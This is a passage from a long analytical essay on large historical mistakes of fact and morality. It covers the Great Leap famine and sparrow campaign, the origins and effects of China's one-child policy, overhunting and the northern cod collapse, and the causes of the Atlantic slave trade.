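The causes worked in combination, so it would be wrong to add these percentages together and attribute the remainder to false theories. A high quota does little harm after a good harvest, but after a failed one it kills far more people than a reduced quota would. Frank and colleagues doubt that, without the procurement rules, the loss of the sparrows would have caused all the deaths they measured. Counties that suited sparrows lost more grain than others, yet the state raised their quotas, probably because officials expected fewer sparrows to mean more grain. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still saying that yields had been "growing steadily" thanks to the campaign.

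The only deaths that researchers have traced to a particular false theory are the 6.5 per cent from the sparrow campaign, and procurement contributed to those too. Close planting and deep ploughing must have caused some others. Inflexible procurement explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Bad farming theories can account for only part of the rest, because labour lost to steelmaking, weak work incentives in the communes, official zeal and possibly the weather also contributed. Bad biology probably caused a minority of the deaths directly. It did more damage indirectly, by making impossible harvest reports believable, which helped to justify high quotas.

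The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed up to 6.5 million people under a similar system of forced procurement, before Lysenko came to dominate Soviet agriculture. A state can evidently cause a famine this way without close planting or a war on sparrows. The belief that planners could run all of a country's farming from the centre was also a mistaken theory. But central planning gave the state control of the grain it needed to feed cities and pay for imported machinery, so the belief was partly motivated by the state's interests.

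In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the waste and the exaggerated reports. Mao dismissed him, and the party then accused more than three million people of similar views. That autumn officials took too much grain from the villages, and the death rate peaked the following spring. Most of the famine's victims were still alive when Peng wrote his letter. The state had some grain to give them, since planners had been putting 4 to 5 million tonnes a year into reserve and exporting about 2 per cent of the harvest, but it did not begin sending grain to the stricken countryside until 1961. Farmers can make up for a bad harvest the next year, but many died before they could because the party had punished people who reported the shortage.

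### Missile science and the one-child policy

After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders wanted to base policy on science and were more open to ideas from the West. Demography was weak in China, but weapons research had kept its funding and prestige. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) traces the one-child policy to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. Song had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of how to control complex systems. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

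Engineers guide a missile by predicting its path and calculating what adjustments will bring it to the target. Song's group treated population in much the same way. In a simplified version of such a model, P(a,t) is the number of people aged a in year t, and s(a) is the share of them who live another year. Then

P(a+1, t+1) = s(a) × P(a,t),

and the number of babies is

P(0, t+1) = F(t) × Σ h(a) × W(a,t).

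W is the number of women of each age, and h is the share of a woman's births that occur at that age. F is the *total fertility rate*, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. A government cannot change how many women there already are, so it has to control F. Once an engineer chooses a target population, the equations give the values of F that will reach it.

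Song and a colleague calculated in 1980 that if fertility stayed at three births per woman, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050, about three times as many as it had then. The arithmetic was sound, but the assumption was odd, because fertility had just fallen from almost six births per woman in 1970 to under three. The equations also leave out what parents want and how they might respond to schooling, higher incomes or life in a city. The conceptual mistake was to treat a projection based on constant fertility as a forecast, and to overlook that fertility, unlike a missile's path, depends on the decisions of millions of couples, who may respond to a rule in different ways.

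The sense of crisis came from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to warn that a growing population and economy would exhaust the earth's resources. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) finds that the one-child policy's core ideas came from Western science rather than communist doctrine. Greenhalgh argues that Song Jian modified the Club of Rome's work arbitrarily and convinced the leadership that limiting almost every couple to one child was the only solution. Marketplace (2010) reports her account that his computer projections "wowed" important meetings on population. Deng Xiaoping also had a political reason to listen, because he hoped to secure his legitimacy by raising incomes per person, and slower population growth would help.

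Song's theory explains at most why the limit became one child, because China was already forcing people to limit their families. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) quotes Mao complaining in 1957 that factories had plans for cloth and steel, but "there is no plan for producing humans". From the early 1970s, a campaign known as "later, longer, fewer" required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local officials monitored women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Surgeons sterilised 1.74 million women in 1971 and 2.95 million in 1973. The belief that a state may decide how many children a woman has was a moral mistake that predated the missile scientists' projections.

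Whyte and colleagues also challenge the popular story that Mao silenced the economist Ma Yinchu for recommending birth control in 1957, and that China had 300 million extra births as a result. Ma was largely repeating what Mao had said that year. The party criticised Ma but never labelled him a rightist, and he was 78 when he left his university post in 1960. Voluntary birth control programmes expanded again soon afterwards.

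From 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a demographer in Shanxi province, argued for a limit of two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that his plan could keep the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000, so the government had an alternative that met its own goal. The state let Liang test the plan in one county and did not imprison him for proposing it, but then ignored him, according to the title of Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*.

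### The Yicheng trial

Liang's two-child trial began in July 1985 in Yicheng, a mostly rural county in Shanxi. Rural couples there could have two children if they married three years later than the law required and the wife had her first child at 24 and her second at 30. They had to use contraception between births and accept sterilisation after the second. About a dozen other places tried a two-child rule, but from the late 1980s most had to give it up.

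Yicheng's population grew by 22.8 per cent between 1982 and 2010, compared with 29.8 per cent nationally and 41.2 per cent in Shanxi as a whole, according to China Daily's *Two-child study quells fears of a baby boom* (2013). These figures are weak evidence that Yicheng's looser, two-child rule slowed growth, because the area's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s and its officials enforced their limits harshly.

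Qin and Wang (2017), in *Too early or too late*, made a fairer comparison. They estimated Yicheng's birth rate under the one-child policy by taking a weighted average of other Shanxi counties, with weights chosen to match Yicheng's birth rate before 1985. Up to 1990, Yicheng's actual birth rate did not differ significantly from the estimate, probably because neither rule was strictly enforced. Yicheng had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people than estimated in 2000, and 1.97 more in 2010.

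They describe the effect as limited and think even these figures may be too high. Still, it is not trivial compared with a national birth rate of about 12 to 14 per 1,000 at the time. Two extra births per 1,000 in a country of 1.3 billion would be 2.6 million a year, or 65 million from 1991 to 2015. Results from one rural county cannot establish the national figure, and most rural couples elsewhere could already have a second child if their first was a girl. But the trial suggests that the stricter rule prevented tens of millions of births that a two-child limit would have allowed.

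### How many births the limits prevented

Chinese officials say that birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues reject this claim, especially when officials attribute the whole number to the one-child policy. As much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the policy began. Development also reduces birth rates without coercion, and China's incomes, schooling and cities grew extremely fast after 1978. Whyte and colleagues point to sixteen countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 and had large declines without similar limits. Critics of the official figure suggest that the one-child policy itself prevented about 100 million births.

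Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, used the critics' own sixteen countries to calculate how much larger China's population would have been if its fertility had followed theirs, which the critics had not done. With the group's average fertility, China would have had 520 million more people in 2015. If it had followed Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, it would have had 360 million more. If its fertility had declined as slowly as India's, it would have had 940 million more, and its population would have reached 3.3 billion by 2060, similar to the alarming growth that Song's group had projected. Goodkind considers India a poor match because its people had less schooling.

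He also doubts that development alone could have lowered fertility so early. China reached 1.5 births per woman when its income per person was $2,880, less than a third of Thailand's at the same fertility rate. Taiwan did not reach that rate until its income per person exceeded $27,000.

The two sides agree that the campaign of the 1970s had a large effect, but disagree about what would have happened after 1979 without the one-child policy. Goodkind attributes 400 million of the 520 million to that policy. According to Science's *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017), he assumes that fertility would otherwise have jumped from 2.8 births per woman in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980. His critics call this assumption the secret ingredient in his calculation. He has reasons for it. In 1980 the government lowered the minimum age of marriage, and women whom it had stopped from having children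 in the 1970s might have had them then. The end of collective farming also weakened enforcement and left parents more dependent on their children in old age.

In *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) build a "synthetic China" from data on other countries, using the same method as the Yicheng study. They conclude that if China had kept the rules of the 1970s, its fertility and population would have been statistically very similar to the actual figures. Goodkind (2019) replies in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* that South Korea makes up 75 per cent of their comparison for the one-child period, although its development was at least two decades ahead of China's. He also finds it implausible that a programme which sterilised nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s made no difference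 to births.

That last point is persuasive, and an estimate of zero is hard to believe. But most of the 400 million depends on a sudden jump to four births per woman, which is a lot to assume. The Yicheng trial also points to a smaller number, though it compares the policy with another coercive limit rather than with free choice. The birth limits as a whole may well have reduced the population by several hundred million, but the final step down to one child probably had a much smaller effect.

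### What ending the policy could not restore

China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and governments have since offered parents money and other incentives. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that neither the looser rules nor the incentives have raised fertility significantly, and considers whether growing up as only children has led people to want small families. If so, the policy helped create a preference that outlasted it. If economic development had instead already made small families normal, the limit had become unnecessary long before 2016. Local governments had a financial interest in keeping the limit because they collected the fines for unauthorised children, typically two to seven years' income per child.

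China's birth rate was 7.52 per 1,000 people in 2021, then the lowest since 1949, according to *The challenges of the low birth rate in China*. For 2025, the national statistics bureau reported 7.92 million births, or 5.63 per 1,000, and a population of 1.405 billion, down 3.39 million from a year earlier.

The age structure is much harder to change than low fertility, which couples could still reverse by deciding to have more children. No policy can now add people to the generations born between 1980 and 2015. Because those generations include fewer women, they will have fewer children even if each woman has as many as before. Goodkind calculates that the gap between China's population and what it would have been without birth limits will keep growing long after the limits ended, roughly doubling between 2015 and 2060.

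China's shortage of women is permanent for the generations it affects. There were 1.06 boys born for every girl in 1978 and 1.20 in 2000, and in 2010 about 500,000 more boys were still being born each year than the natural ratio would produce. The one-child policy may not be the only cause. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018) notes that the ratio began to rise in 1980, when choosing a child's sex was still costly and overall fertility was fairly flat, and examines whether the reform that returned farming to individual families explains part of the rise.

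Many women who were forced to have abortions or sterilisations under China's one-child policy are now too old to have the children they wanted. *Family Resource Dilution in Expanded Families* cites an estimate that mainland China had more than 220 million only children at the end of 2015. *Exploring the Dynamics between Specialization and De-Specialization of Welfare Experiences* describes how the government classes parents as a "special family" and offers them some support if their only child dies or becomes disabled and they have no other child. Most of these parents obeyed the policy when they were young enough to have a second child.

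## The belief that nature could not be used up

China could bring its sparrows back because other countries still had some. Extinction is the clearest kind of irreversible outcome, but until about 1800 most educated Europeans believed it could not happen. Hunters wiped out some species before naturalists had settled whether extinction was possible, and kept hunting others towards it long afterwards, so that belief is at most part of the explanation for the losses.

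### The doctrine that no species dies out

The belief came partly from the Bible. Many people assumed that the Creation had produced every species in a single perfect event and that none could disappear, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of a book on the great auk. Thomas Jefferson based a similar view on the orderliness of nature. In a 1787 passage reproduced in Monticello's *Species Extinction*, he listed the mammoth among living animals, although he knew it only from bones and reports. He wrote that nature had never "formed any link in her great work so weak as to be broken".

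Ten years later Jefferson applied the same reasoning to some huge claws from a cave in western Virginia, which belonged to an extinct ground sloth. In the *Extract from Thomas Jefferson’s Memoir on the Megalonyx*, he argued that the bones proved the animal had once existed, and that it probably still did, because a species that nature has set in motion probably stays in motion. If nature could lose one species, he added, it could lose others one by one until nothing was left, which he thought absurd. This was a conceptual mistake, because his theory led him to treat the bones of an extinct species as evidence that it was still alive.

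The French anatomist Georges Cuvier made the case for extinction in 1796. He compared the teeth and jaws of mammoths with those of African and Indian elephants and showed that the mammoth was a different species from both. An animal that large could hardly survive unnoticed, as a small sea creature might. Jefferson seems to have become less certain that species could not die out, since in 1803 he asked the explorers Lewis and Clark to look for signs of animals that might be "rare or extinct".

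Cuvier blamed extinctions on ancient natural catastrophes, so a reader could accept his argument and still think hunters were harmless. In 1848 the English naturalist Hugh Strickland described the dodo as a species that people had destroyed. Ten years later the English ornithologists John Wolley and Alfred Newton went to Iceland to find the great auk, a large flightless seabird. Bad weather kept them from reaching its last known breeding place, the rock of Eldey, and they learned that nobody had seen the bird for years, according to the London Review of Books' *The Last of Its Kind*. They interviewed local people about the last hunts instead, and Newton came to see extinction as something people were still causing.

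### The sea cow and the great auk

Steller's sea cow, a slow relative of the manatee that grew to about eight metres, died out before Jefferson or Cuvier wrote about extinction. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741, after his ship was wrecked on Bering Island in the North Pacific. Russian fur hunters then began to winter on the islands and live on its meat, and they killed the last one on record in 1768. Using a population model, Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley estimated in 2006 that the crews killed more than seven times as many sea cows as the species could sustain. They blame the wasteful hunting partly on a mistaken belief that the supply was infinite. But little evidence survives of what the hunters believed, and according to one later account, a mining engineer named Yakovlev asked the authorities in Kamchatka in 1755 to restrict the hunt.

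People killed the great auk for its feathers, fat, meat and oil, according to Live Science's *'It was clearly a human assault on the species'*. In 1785 the trader George Cartwright warned that crews who spent the summer killing birds for feathers on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, would soon leave almost none. A volcanic eruption in 1830 sank one of the bird's last refuges near Iceland. Pálsson writes in *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction* that the keeper of Durham University's bird collection visited Iceland in 1833 and 1837 without seeing one. Fishermen killed the last known breeding pair in 1844 for a dealer who supplied collectors.

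The sea cow disappeared 28 years before Cuvier presented his case, and the last known pair of great auks died 14 years before Newton's trip. Ignorance may therefore have contributed to both losses. But Yakovlev and Cartwright could see the danger without a general theory, because there were fewer animals than before. And collectors in the 1840s wanted great auks because the birds were rare.

Much older extinctions may not have depended on this belief either. *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (Smith, 1975) suggests that prehistoric hunters wiped out mammoths and other large herding animals because these animals took little effort to hunt, bred slowly and could be killed by anyone. Climate change is a rival explanation for these extinctions.

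### Hunting animals that nobody owns

Vernon Smith's explanation is a version of what the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons in 1968. A hunter who kills an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who hunts there later shares the loss from a smaller herd. Sparing the animal does the hunter little good, because somebody else will probably shoot it. The economist H. Scott Gordon had made a similar argument about fisheries in 1954. As long as fishing is profitable, more boats arrive, until the catch barely covers their costs.

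This is also a coordination failure, but unlike in footbinding, each hunter gains by killing more no matter what the others do. A pledge to stop would therefore need constant policing.

Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, show how such hunting can destroy a species. Let S be the number of animals, K the most that the habitat can support and M the fewest that can keep breeding successfully. In their model the population grows each year by

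G(S) = rS(1 − S/K)(S/M − 1),

where r measures how fast the species breeds. If S falls below M, growth is negative and the species dies out even if hunting stops. Hunters take a share h of the population, so their catch is hS. The share rises with better weapons, more customers or a stronger taste for the product.

The model does not include the hunters' beliefs. In it, the population's fastest possible growth rate is r(1 − v)²/4v, where v = M/K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land can support 1,000,000 animals (K), that an unhunted herd dies out if it falls below 100,000 (M), and that r is 0.1. The fastest growth rate is then about 20 per cent a year. If hunters take 10 per cent of the herd each year, a large herd settles at about 870,000, but it will die out if a drought or epidemic reduces it below about 230,000. If they take 25 per cent, a herd of any size will die out.

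Between 10 and 15 million American bison lived on the Great Plains in 1865. Few people could sell the hides until 1871, when English tanners learned to make strong leather from them. A crew of four could then take 1,500 hides a month, worth about $4,500, at a time when a ranch or railway hand earned $50. Hunters killed nearly all the bison in little more than ten years, and a Smithsonian expedition later in the 1880s found perhaps a hundred of the wild northern herd. Observers had wrongly expected a slow decline like the earlier one east of the Mississippi, but a correct forecast would have given each hunter a reason to hurry. Taylor and Weder note that some of today's bison descend from animals that people such as the Texas rancher Charles Goodnight had protected, which suggests that ownership could save a herd while hides were still valuable.

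### When an owner profits from extinction

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of an animal population, even one with no false beliefs about it, may make the most money by killing every animal. This happens only if the last animals are still worth more than they cost to catch and money invested elsewhere grows faster than the population can.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 animals, each worth $100 after the costs of hunting, and the herd grows by 5 per cent a year at best. The owner can kill 50 animals a year forever and earn $5,000 a year, or kill all 1,000 now, invest the $100,000 at 10 per cent and earn $10,000 a year. Letting the herd grow first doesn't help, because it grows more slowly than the invested money.

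| Years from now | Value of the herd if left to grow at 5% | Value of the money if the owner sells now and earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $105,000 | $110,000 |
| 10 | $162,889 | $259,374 |
| 30 | $432,194 | $1,744,940 |

The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers were destroying their own livelihood until he read Clark's papers. Because money in the bank grows faster than whale populations, a whaling company makes the most money by hunting until no profit remains and investing the proceeds elsewhere. However, companies from several countries were competing for the same whales, so whaling is not a clean test of Clark's result.

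The condition about the last animals is often false, because scarce animals are harder to find. Suppose that the hide sells for $120 and that catching an animal costs $20,000 divided by the number left. With 1,000 animals the cost is $20, which gives the $100 profit in the example. With 167 left the cost reaches $120, so the owner will stop there or sooner. Sinn (1982) found that adding one of Gordon's assumptions to a similar model by Vernon Smith made even a very slow-breeding species worth keeping. But 167 animals may be too few to breed. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) proved that when a species needs a minimum number to survive and is already scarce enough, killing the rest is the most profitable choice at any rate of return.

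Hunting usually slows as a species becomes rare because the remaining animals cost more to find, but this did not protect the sea cow or the great auk. The crews who ate sea cows had come for furs and would have been on the islands anyway, while collectors paid more for great auks as the birds became rarer.

Clark's owner makes no factual error but may still make a moral mistake if a species has value beyond its sale price or if future generations have a claim to it.

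### Huxley on the sea fisheries

Thomas Huxley, one of Britain's leading biologists, made the best-known statement that people could not use up a natural resource, and he made it after Newton's discovery. His *Inaugural Address* (1883), given at a fisheries exhibition in London, declared that the cod, herring and mackerel fisheries, and probably all the great sea fisheries, were inexhaustible. He meant that "nothing we do seriously affects the number of the fish", and concluded that regulating these fisheries was useless.

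Huxley argued that fishermen caught an insignificant share of the fish, and that so many fish died of other causes that fishing could not noticeably add to the deaths. He calculated that one square mile of a dense cod shoal off Norway's Lofoten Islands held at least 120 million fish. All the Norwegian fisheries together took no more than 80 million cod a year, and shoals kept arriving for two months. If each cod in that square mile ate one herring a day, together they would eat 840 million in a week, at least twice as many as all the Norwegian fisheries caught. He inferred that people took less than 5 per cent of either the cod or the herring.

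His reasoning had two weak points. The cod in the shoals had gathered from a wide area to spawn, so the density of the shoals was a poor guide to the total number of cod. And most natural deaths are among eggs and young fish, whereas boats catch many of the adults that have survived to breed.

But Huxley limited his claim to "our present modes of fishing", and steam was only beginning to change those. He also said that people could exhaust salmon rivers and oyster beds. For such fisheries, he thought closed seasons and size limits would fail unless the law also limited the number caught. He opposed other rules partly on moral grounds, saying that a needless law would turn a poor fisherman into a criminal for doing what his father had done.

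Huxley's view affected policy. He had served on a royal commission that reached similar conclusions in 1866, and Parliament repealed many fishing restrictions two years later. But his view explains much less about the most famous fishery collapse, which happened under a government that set a catch limit every year.

### The northern cod

Catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when trawlers from many countries fished there freely. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 miles from shore, which covered most of the stock and largely ended unrestricted international fishing. Canadian managers aimed for boats to take about 18 per cent of the harvestable fish each year, but the boats took roughly twice that proportion because government scientists had overestimated how many fish there were.

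Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, describe how the error survived. Trawlers' catch rates had been rising since 1983, while research surveys showed a decline, and the scientists assessing the stock assumed that its true abundance lay between the two measures. In 1986 George Winters, a scientist in the fisheries department, argued that its assessments had been too high since 1977 and relied too heavily on the trawlers. Researchers at Memorial University, working for inshore fishermen whose catches had fallen, reached the same conclusion. The department dismissed their report as superficial, although its own advisory committee had found much the same overestimates. The autumn 1986 survey then gave an extremely high count, which the department used even though the stock could not have grown so much in a year.

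The conceptual mistake was to assume that catch rates fall in step with the number of fish. A trawler's catch per hour is q × N, where N is the size of the stock and q is the share of it caught in an hour's trawling. If N halves while q doubles, the catch rate stays the same. Hutchings found evidence of something like this in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*. The proportion of very large hauls, over 500 kilograms, stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992 and then fell to zero, apparently because the remaining cod still gathered in a few dense groups that trawlers could find. It is unclear how much this error mattered. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* tests the usual account and warns that researchers have not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data.

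Interests and politics also affected the catch limits. In 1990 the scientists calculated that meeting the conservation target would require limiting the 1991 catch to 100,000 tonnes, but they advised that such a deep cut was unnecessary. A committee of officials and industry representatives then considered only options from 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes, and the minister chose 190,000. The mistake was avoidable, since critics had made the main arguments four years earlier, but correcting it would have immediately put people out of work.

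The government closed the northern cod fishery in July 1992, after the weight of spawning fish had fallen nearly a hundredfold. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026). Officials expected the closure to last two years and projected that spawning cod could reach 600,000 tonnes by 1994. Reaching that level would have required the stock to grow by 126 to 200 per cent a year, but published estimates of its growth rate ranged from 9 to 19 per cent. At the published rates, a sixfold increase would take between 10 and 20 years.

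Hutchings and Ransom Myers concluded in 1994 that overfishing alone had caused the collapse, and rejected the theory that cold water was responsible. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no sign that fewer young fish than usual had been joining the stocks, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent drop in that number.

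Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) gives the cold a larger role, linking the collapse of the region's ecosystems to both overfishing and extreme cold. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The assessment estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing peaked around 1992–94, at a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of older cod in a year. Evidence of normal numbers of young fish does not rule out such a high death rate, because adults could still have starved. But the assessment also finds that fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Overfishing was probably the main cause, and scarce food may have worsened the collapse and slowed the recovery.

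The closure lasted 32 years. By the start of 2026 the stock had about 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish, up from an estimated 284,000 in 2022 but still less than officials had hoped for by 1994. The department now classes the stock as healthy, and the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the catch limit would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The rating improved partly because the department lowered the limit below which it classes the stock as critical. Under the old limit of about 790,000 tonnes, the stock would still be in the critical zone, according to Oceana Canada's *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod*. The assessment's figures imply that the limit is now about 240,000 tonnes. The department lowered it because it now thinks the sea can support fewer cod, but admits that the rating has improved more than the stock's weight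 alone would justify. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, accepts the new rating but calls the recovery fragile.

Neighbouring stocks have done worse. Fagan's *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026) reports that cod off Newfoundland's south coast are at their lowest recorded level. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990, and in 2025 they were at 30 per cent of the zone's upper limit, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod* (2026). None of these stocks is extinct, so the losses may still be reversible, but some fishing towns emptied during the closure and never recovered.

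### Hunting after the danger was known

The belief that nature could not be used up does badly on the reversal test, because hunting continued after the belief had been discredited. By the time hide hunters reached the Plains, naturalists had known for decades that species could die out, and Alfred Newton had shown that people could cause extinctions.

Sharks are a current example. Demand for shark-fin soup rose with incomes in Asia. Taylor and Weder find that the two main international records of wildlife decline showed the danger to sharks long before governments restricted the trade, and that the restrictions are weak and leave out many threatened species. When one species becomes scarce, buyers turn to others, so the total catch may not fall even as one species after another declines. Judging the state of sharks from the total catch is therefore much the same error that Canada's cod scientists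 made. Fishing continued even though the wildlife records tracked populations separately and so were not subject to this error.

Open access and profit therefore explain most of the killing, and the false belief did more to delay laws against it than to cause it. Huxley opposed limits on sea fishing because he thought they could achieve nothing. Newton, who had learned what happened to the great auk, campaigned for the 1869 law that protected British seabirds in the breeding season. Taylor and Weder report that extinction rates have fallen in many developed countries over the past half-century, as governments passed laws to protect endangered species. Most of the remaining species live in poorer tropical countries, where governments are often less able to enforce such laws.

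## Slavery and its abolition

Hunters and fishermen kept killing after they knew the danger because it was profitable. Slavery was profitable too, yet in 1833 the British Parliament voted to end it in most of the empire. Abolition is therefore the best-known case in which a change in moral belief seems to have ended a profitable practice. To judge whether it did, we need to know whether a moral belief shaped Atlantic slavery in the first place, and whether the correction of that belief was inevitable. If it was inevitable, even a moral mistake this large is eventually corrected, though too late for the people who die under it. If it wasn't, slavery might have remained legal in much of the world.

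The historian David Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, estimates that traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships for the Americas before the last voyage in 1867, that 10.7 million landed, and that 12 to 13 per cent died at sea. His totals differ by 1.8 million people, or about 14 per cent, and part of that difference may be the 125,000 captives whom naval patrols took off slave ships in the nineteenth century. Many others died before they reached a ship. The economist Luis Angeles, in *On the causes of the African Slave Trade*, cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of captives died on the way to the coast. If that held for the whole trade, roughly 3 to 8 million more people died.

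### Why the slaves were African

Europeans wanted workers to produce sugar, tobacco and gold in the Americas, where epidemics had killed most of the native population and too few Europeans would go by choice. Eltis argues that it would have been much cheaper to get slaves in Europe than in Africa. Slave traders in Africa had to work along an unfamiliar coast with deadly diseases and few harbours, far from any European government's protection. By Angeles's figures, reaching the African trading posts took three or four months, and captains then spent five or six more buying captives a few at a time. A return trip from western Europe to the eastern Baltic took a couple of weeks.

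Europe had plenty of convicts, vagrants and prisoners of war, but nobody seriously considered making them slaves. Eltis concludes that a belief about who could be a slave ruled it out. Europeans had bought and sold one another until about the thirteenth century, but by Columbus's time they believed that no European should be enslaved. Most Africans exempted a narrower group from enslavement. Few thought of themselves as Africans, so a merchant who would never sell a member of his own society might sell a captive from a neighboring one. Eltis thinks that without this difference there would have been no African slavery in the Americas.

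Eric Williams, who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery arose from the pursuit of profit. He wrote that "slavery was not born of racism: rather, racism was the consequence of slavery". English colonists used the labour of Native Americans, then poor whites and then Africans, depending on price and supply. More than a quarter of a million white servants went to the colonies, including people who had signed contracts, convicts, prisoners from Oliver Cromwell's wars in Ireland and Scotland, and kidnapping victims. Williams considered cost decisive, because the money that bought a white man's labour for ten years would buy an African for life. Theories of African inferiority came later, to justify what planters were already doing.

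But a servant was a worse bargain partly because he went free. Suppose a buyer pays a price P for n years of work, and could otherwise earn interest at a rate r. The labour then costs him

A = rP / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

a year, before food and clothing. Angeles reports that in the late seventeenth century an African slave cost about £19.61 and worked for some 25 years, and that interest was about 8 per cent, which makes £1.84 a year. By Williams's rule the same sum bought a white servant for ten years, at £2.92 a year. If planters could have kept the servant for life, and he had lived as long, his labour would have cost £1.84 too. The price difference that Williams treats as the cause therefore depends partly on the rule that Eltis is trying to explain.

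A European servant might well have died sooner than an African slave. Coelho and McGuire (2009), in *African and European Bound Labor in the British New World*, give a biological explanation of why some colonies used African labour and others European. Many West Africans had some resistance to malaria and yellow fever, which killed newly arrived Europeans in large numbers. A European slave who survived ten years would have had to cost about £12 to be as good a buy as an African who survived 25. Nobody knows whether European slaves would have sold at that price, since there was no market in them.

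Eltis himself now stresses disease, suggesting in *Atlantic Slave Trading and World History* (2024) that the trade drew on Africa because the long isolation of the Americas had left their peoples with no defence against Old World infections. That explains why planters ran out of Indian labour, but not why planters who were already working white servants to death had to release the survivors.

A historian quoted by Far Outliers (2024) objects that many white servants in the Caribbean were in effect enslaved for life, because they died before their terms ended. This shows that planters had few scruples about white people's suffering. But in every English colony, a servant's children were free, while a slave's children belonged to the owner.

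Barbara Fields, a historian of the American South, explains why planters enslaved Africans but not English labourers without relying on any belief about who could be enslaved. In a 1990 essay on slavery and race in the United States, she argued that English labourers had won customary rights through centuries of struggle with their masters, and that planters could not safely take these rights away. Servants in Virginia were numerous and often armed, and news of their enslavement would have discouraged others from coming. Africans had no such history of bargaining with English employers. Like Williams, Fields thought that racial ideology came afterwards, when Americans who believed everyone had a right to liberty needed a reason to deny it to slaves. Williams's report that pointing at a woman in London and calling her a "spirit", the slang for a kidnapper, was enough to start a riot fits her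 account.

Fields's explanation works less well for prisoners. Cromwell's government had conquered the Irish and had no reason to worry that fewer of them would volunteer, yet it sent them to the colonies as servants, not hereditary slaves. Angeles points out that Christian states fought each other constantly without enslaving their prisoners, while Christians and Muslims enslaved captives from the other side. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this difference, because Muslims could retaliate and did. On the comparison test, this is good evidence that a belief about outsiders helped decide who became a slave.

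Angeles still rejects racism as the cause of the trade. He argues that only Africa offered slaves in such numbers, so Europeans never chose Africans over Chinese or Middle Eastern slaves. A typical state in Atlantic Africa had perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 people, so raiders could find outsiders close to home. In most of Europe and Asia, large states and shared religions had made far more people count as insiders. The evidence is hard to interpret because slave raiding also breaks societies up. Economists found that ethnically divided parts of Africa had exported more slaves, but they think the trade caused the divisions.

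*Africa, Africans, and the Slave Trade* (Eltis, 2024) finds that European merchants generally accepted African rules about who could be enslaved, and that trade broke down when they did not. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown describes some slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria whom traders seized and shipped to the Americas in breach of these rules. The princes eventually got home by way of England and went back to selling slaves, so they seem to have objected to their own enslavement but not to slavery.

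Williams and Fields may be right that people came to believe theories of racial inferiority largely because slavery was profitable, and Eltis may be right that an older belief about outsiders determined who was enslaved. That older belief did not create the demand for sugar, and it would have done far less harm without ocean-going ships. It was an unusual moral mistake because the rule against enslaving Europeans was correct, but Europeans applied it to too few people. In about 1792 the politician Charles James Fox appealed to this existing rule, rather than to a new moral principle, when he asked the House of Commons how it would react if a Bristol ship went to France, bought aristocrats from the democrats and sold them in Jamaica.

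### What abolition cost Britain

Williams also argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. In his account, the West Indian colonies declined after American independence, and the industrialists whom slavery had helped to enrich turned to free trade and no longer needed the colonies. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade figures to dispute this. In the review *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Wyman-McCarthy considers the claim about declining profits disproved but finds that Williams's point about free-market ideas has held up better.

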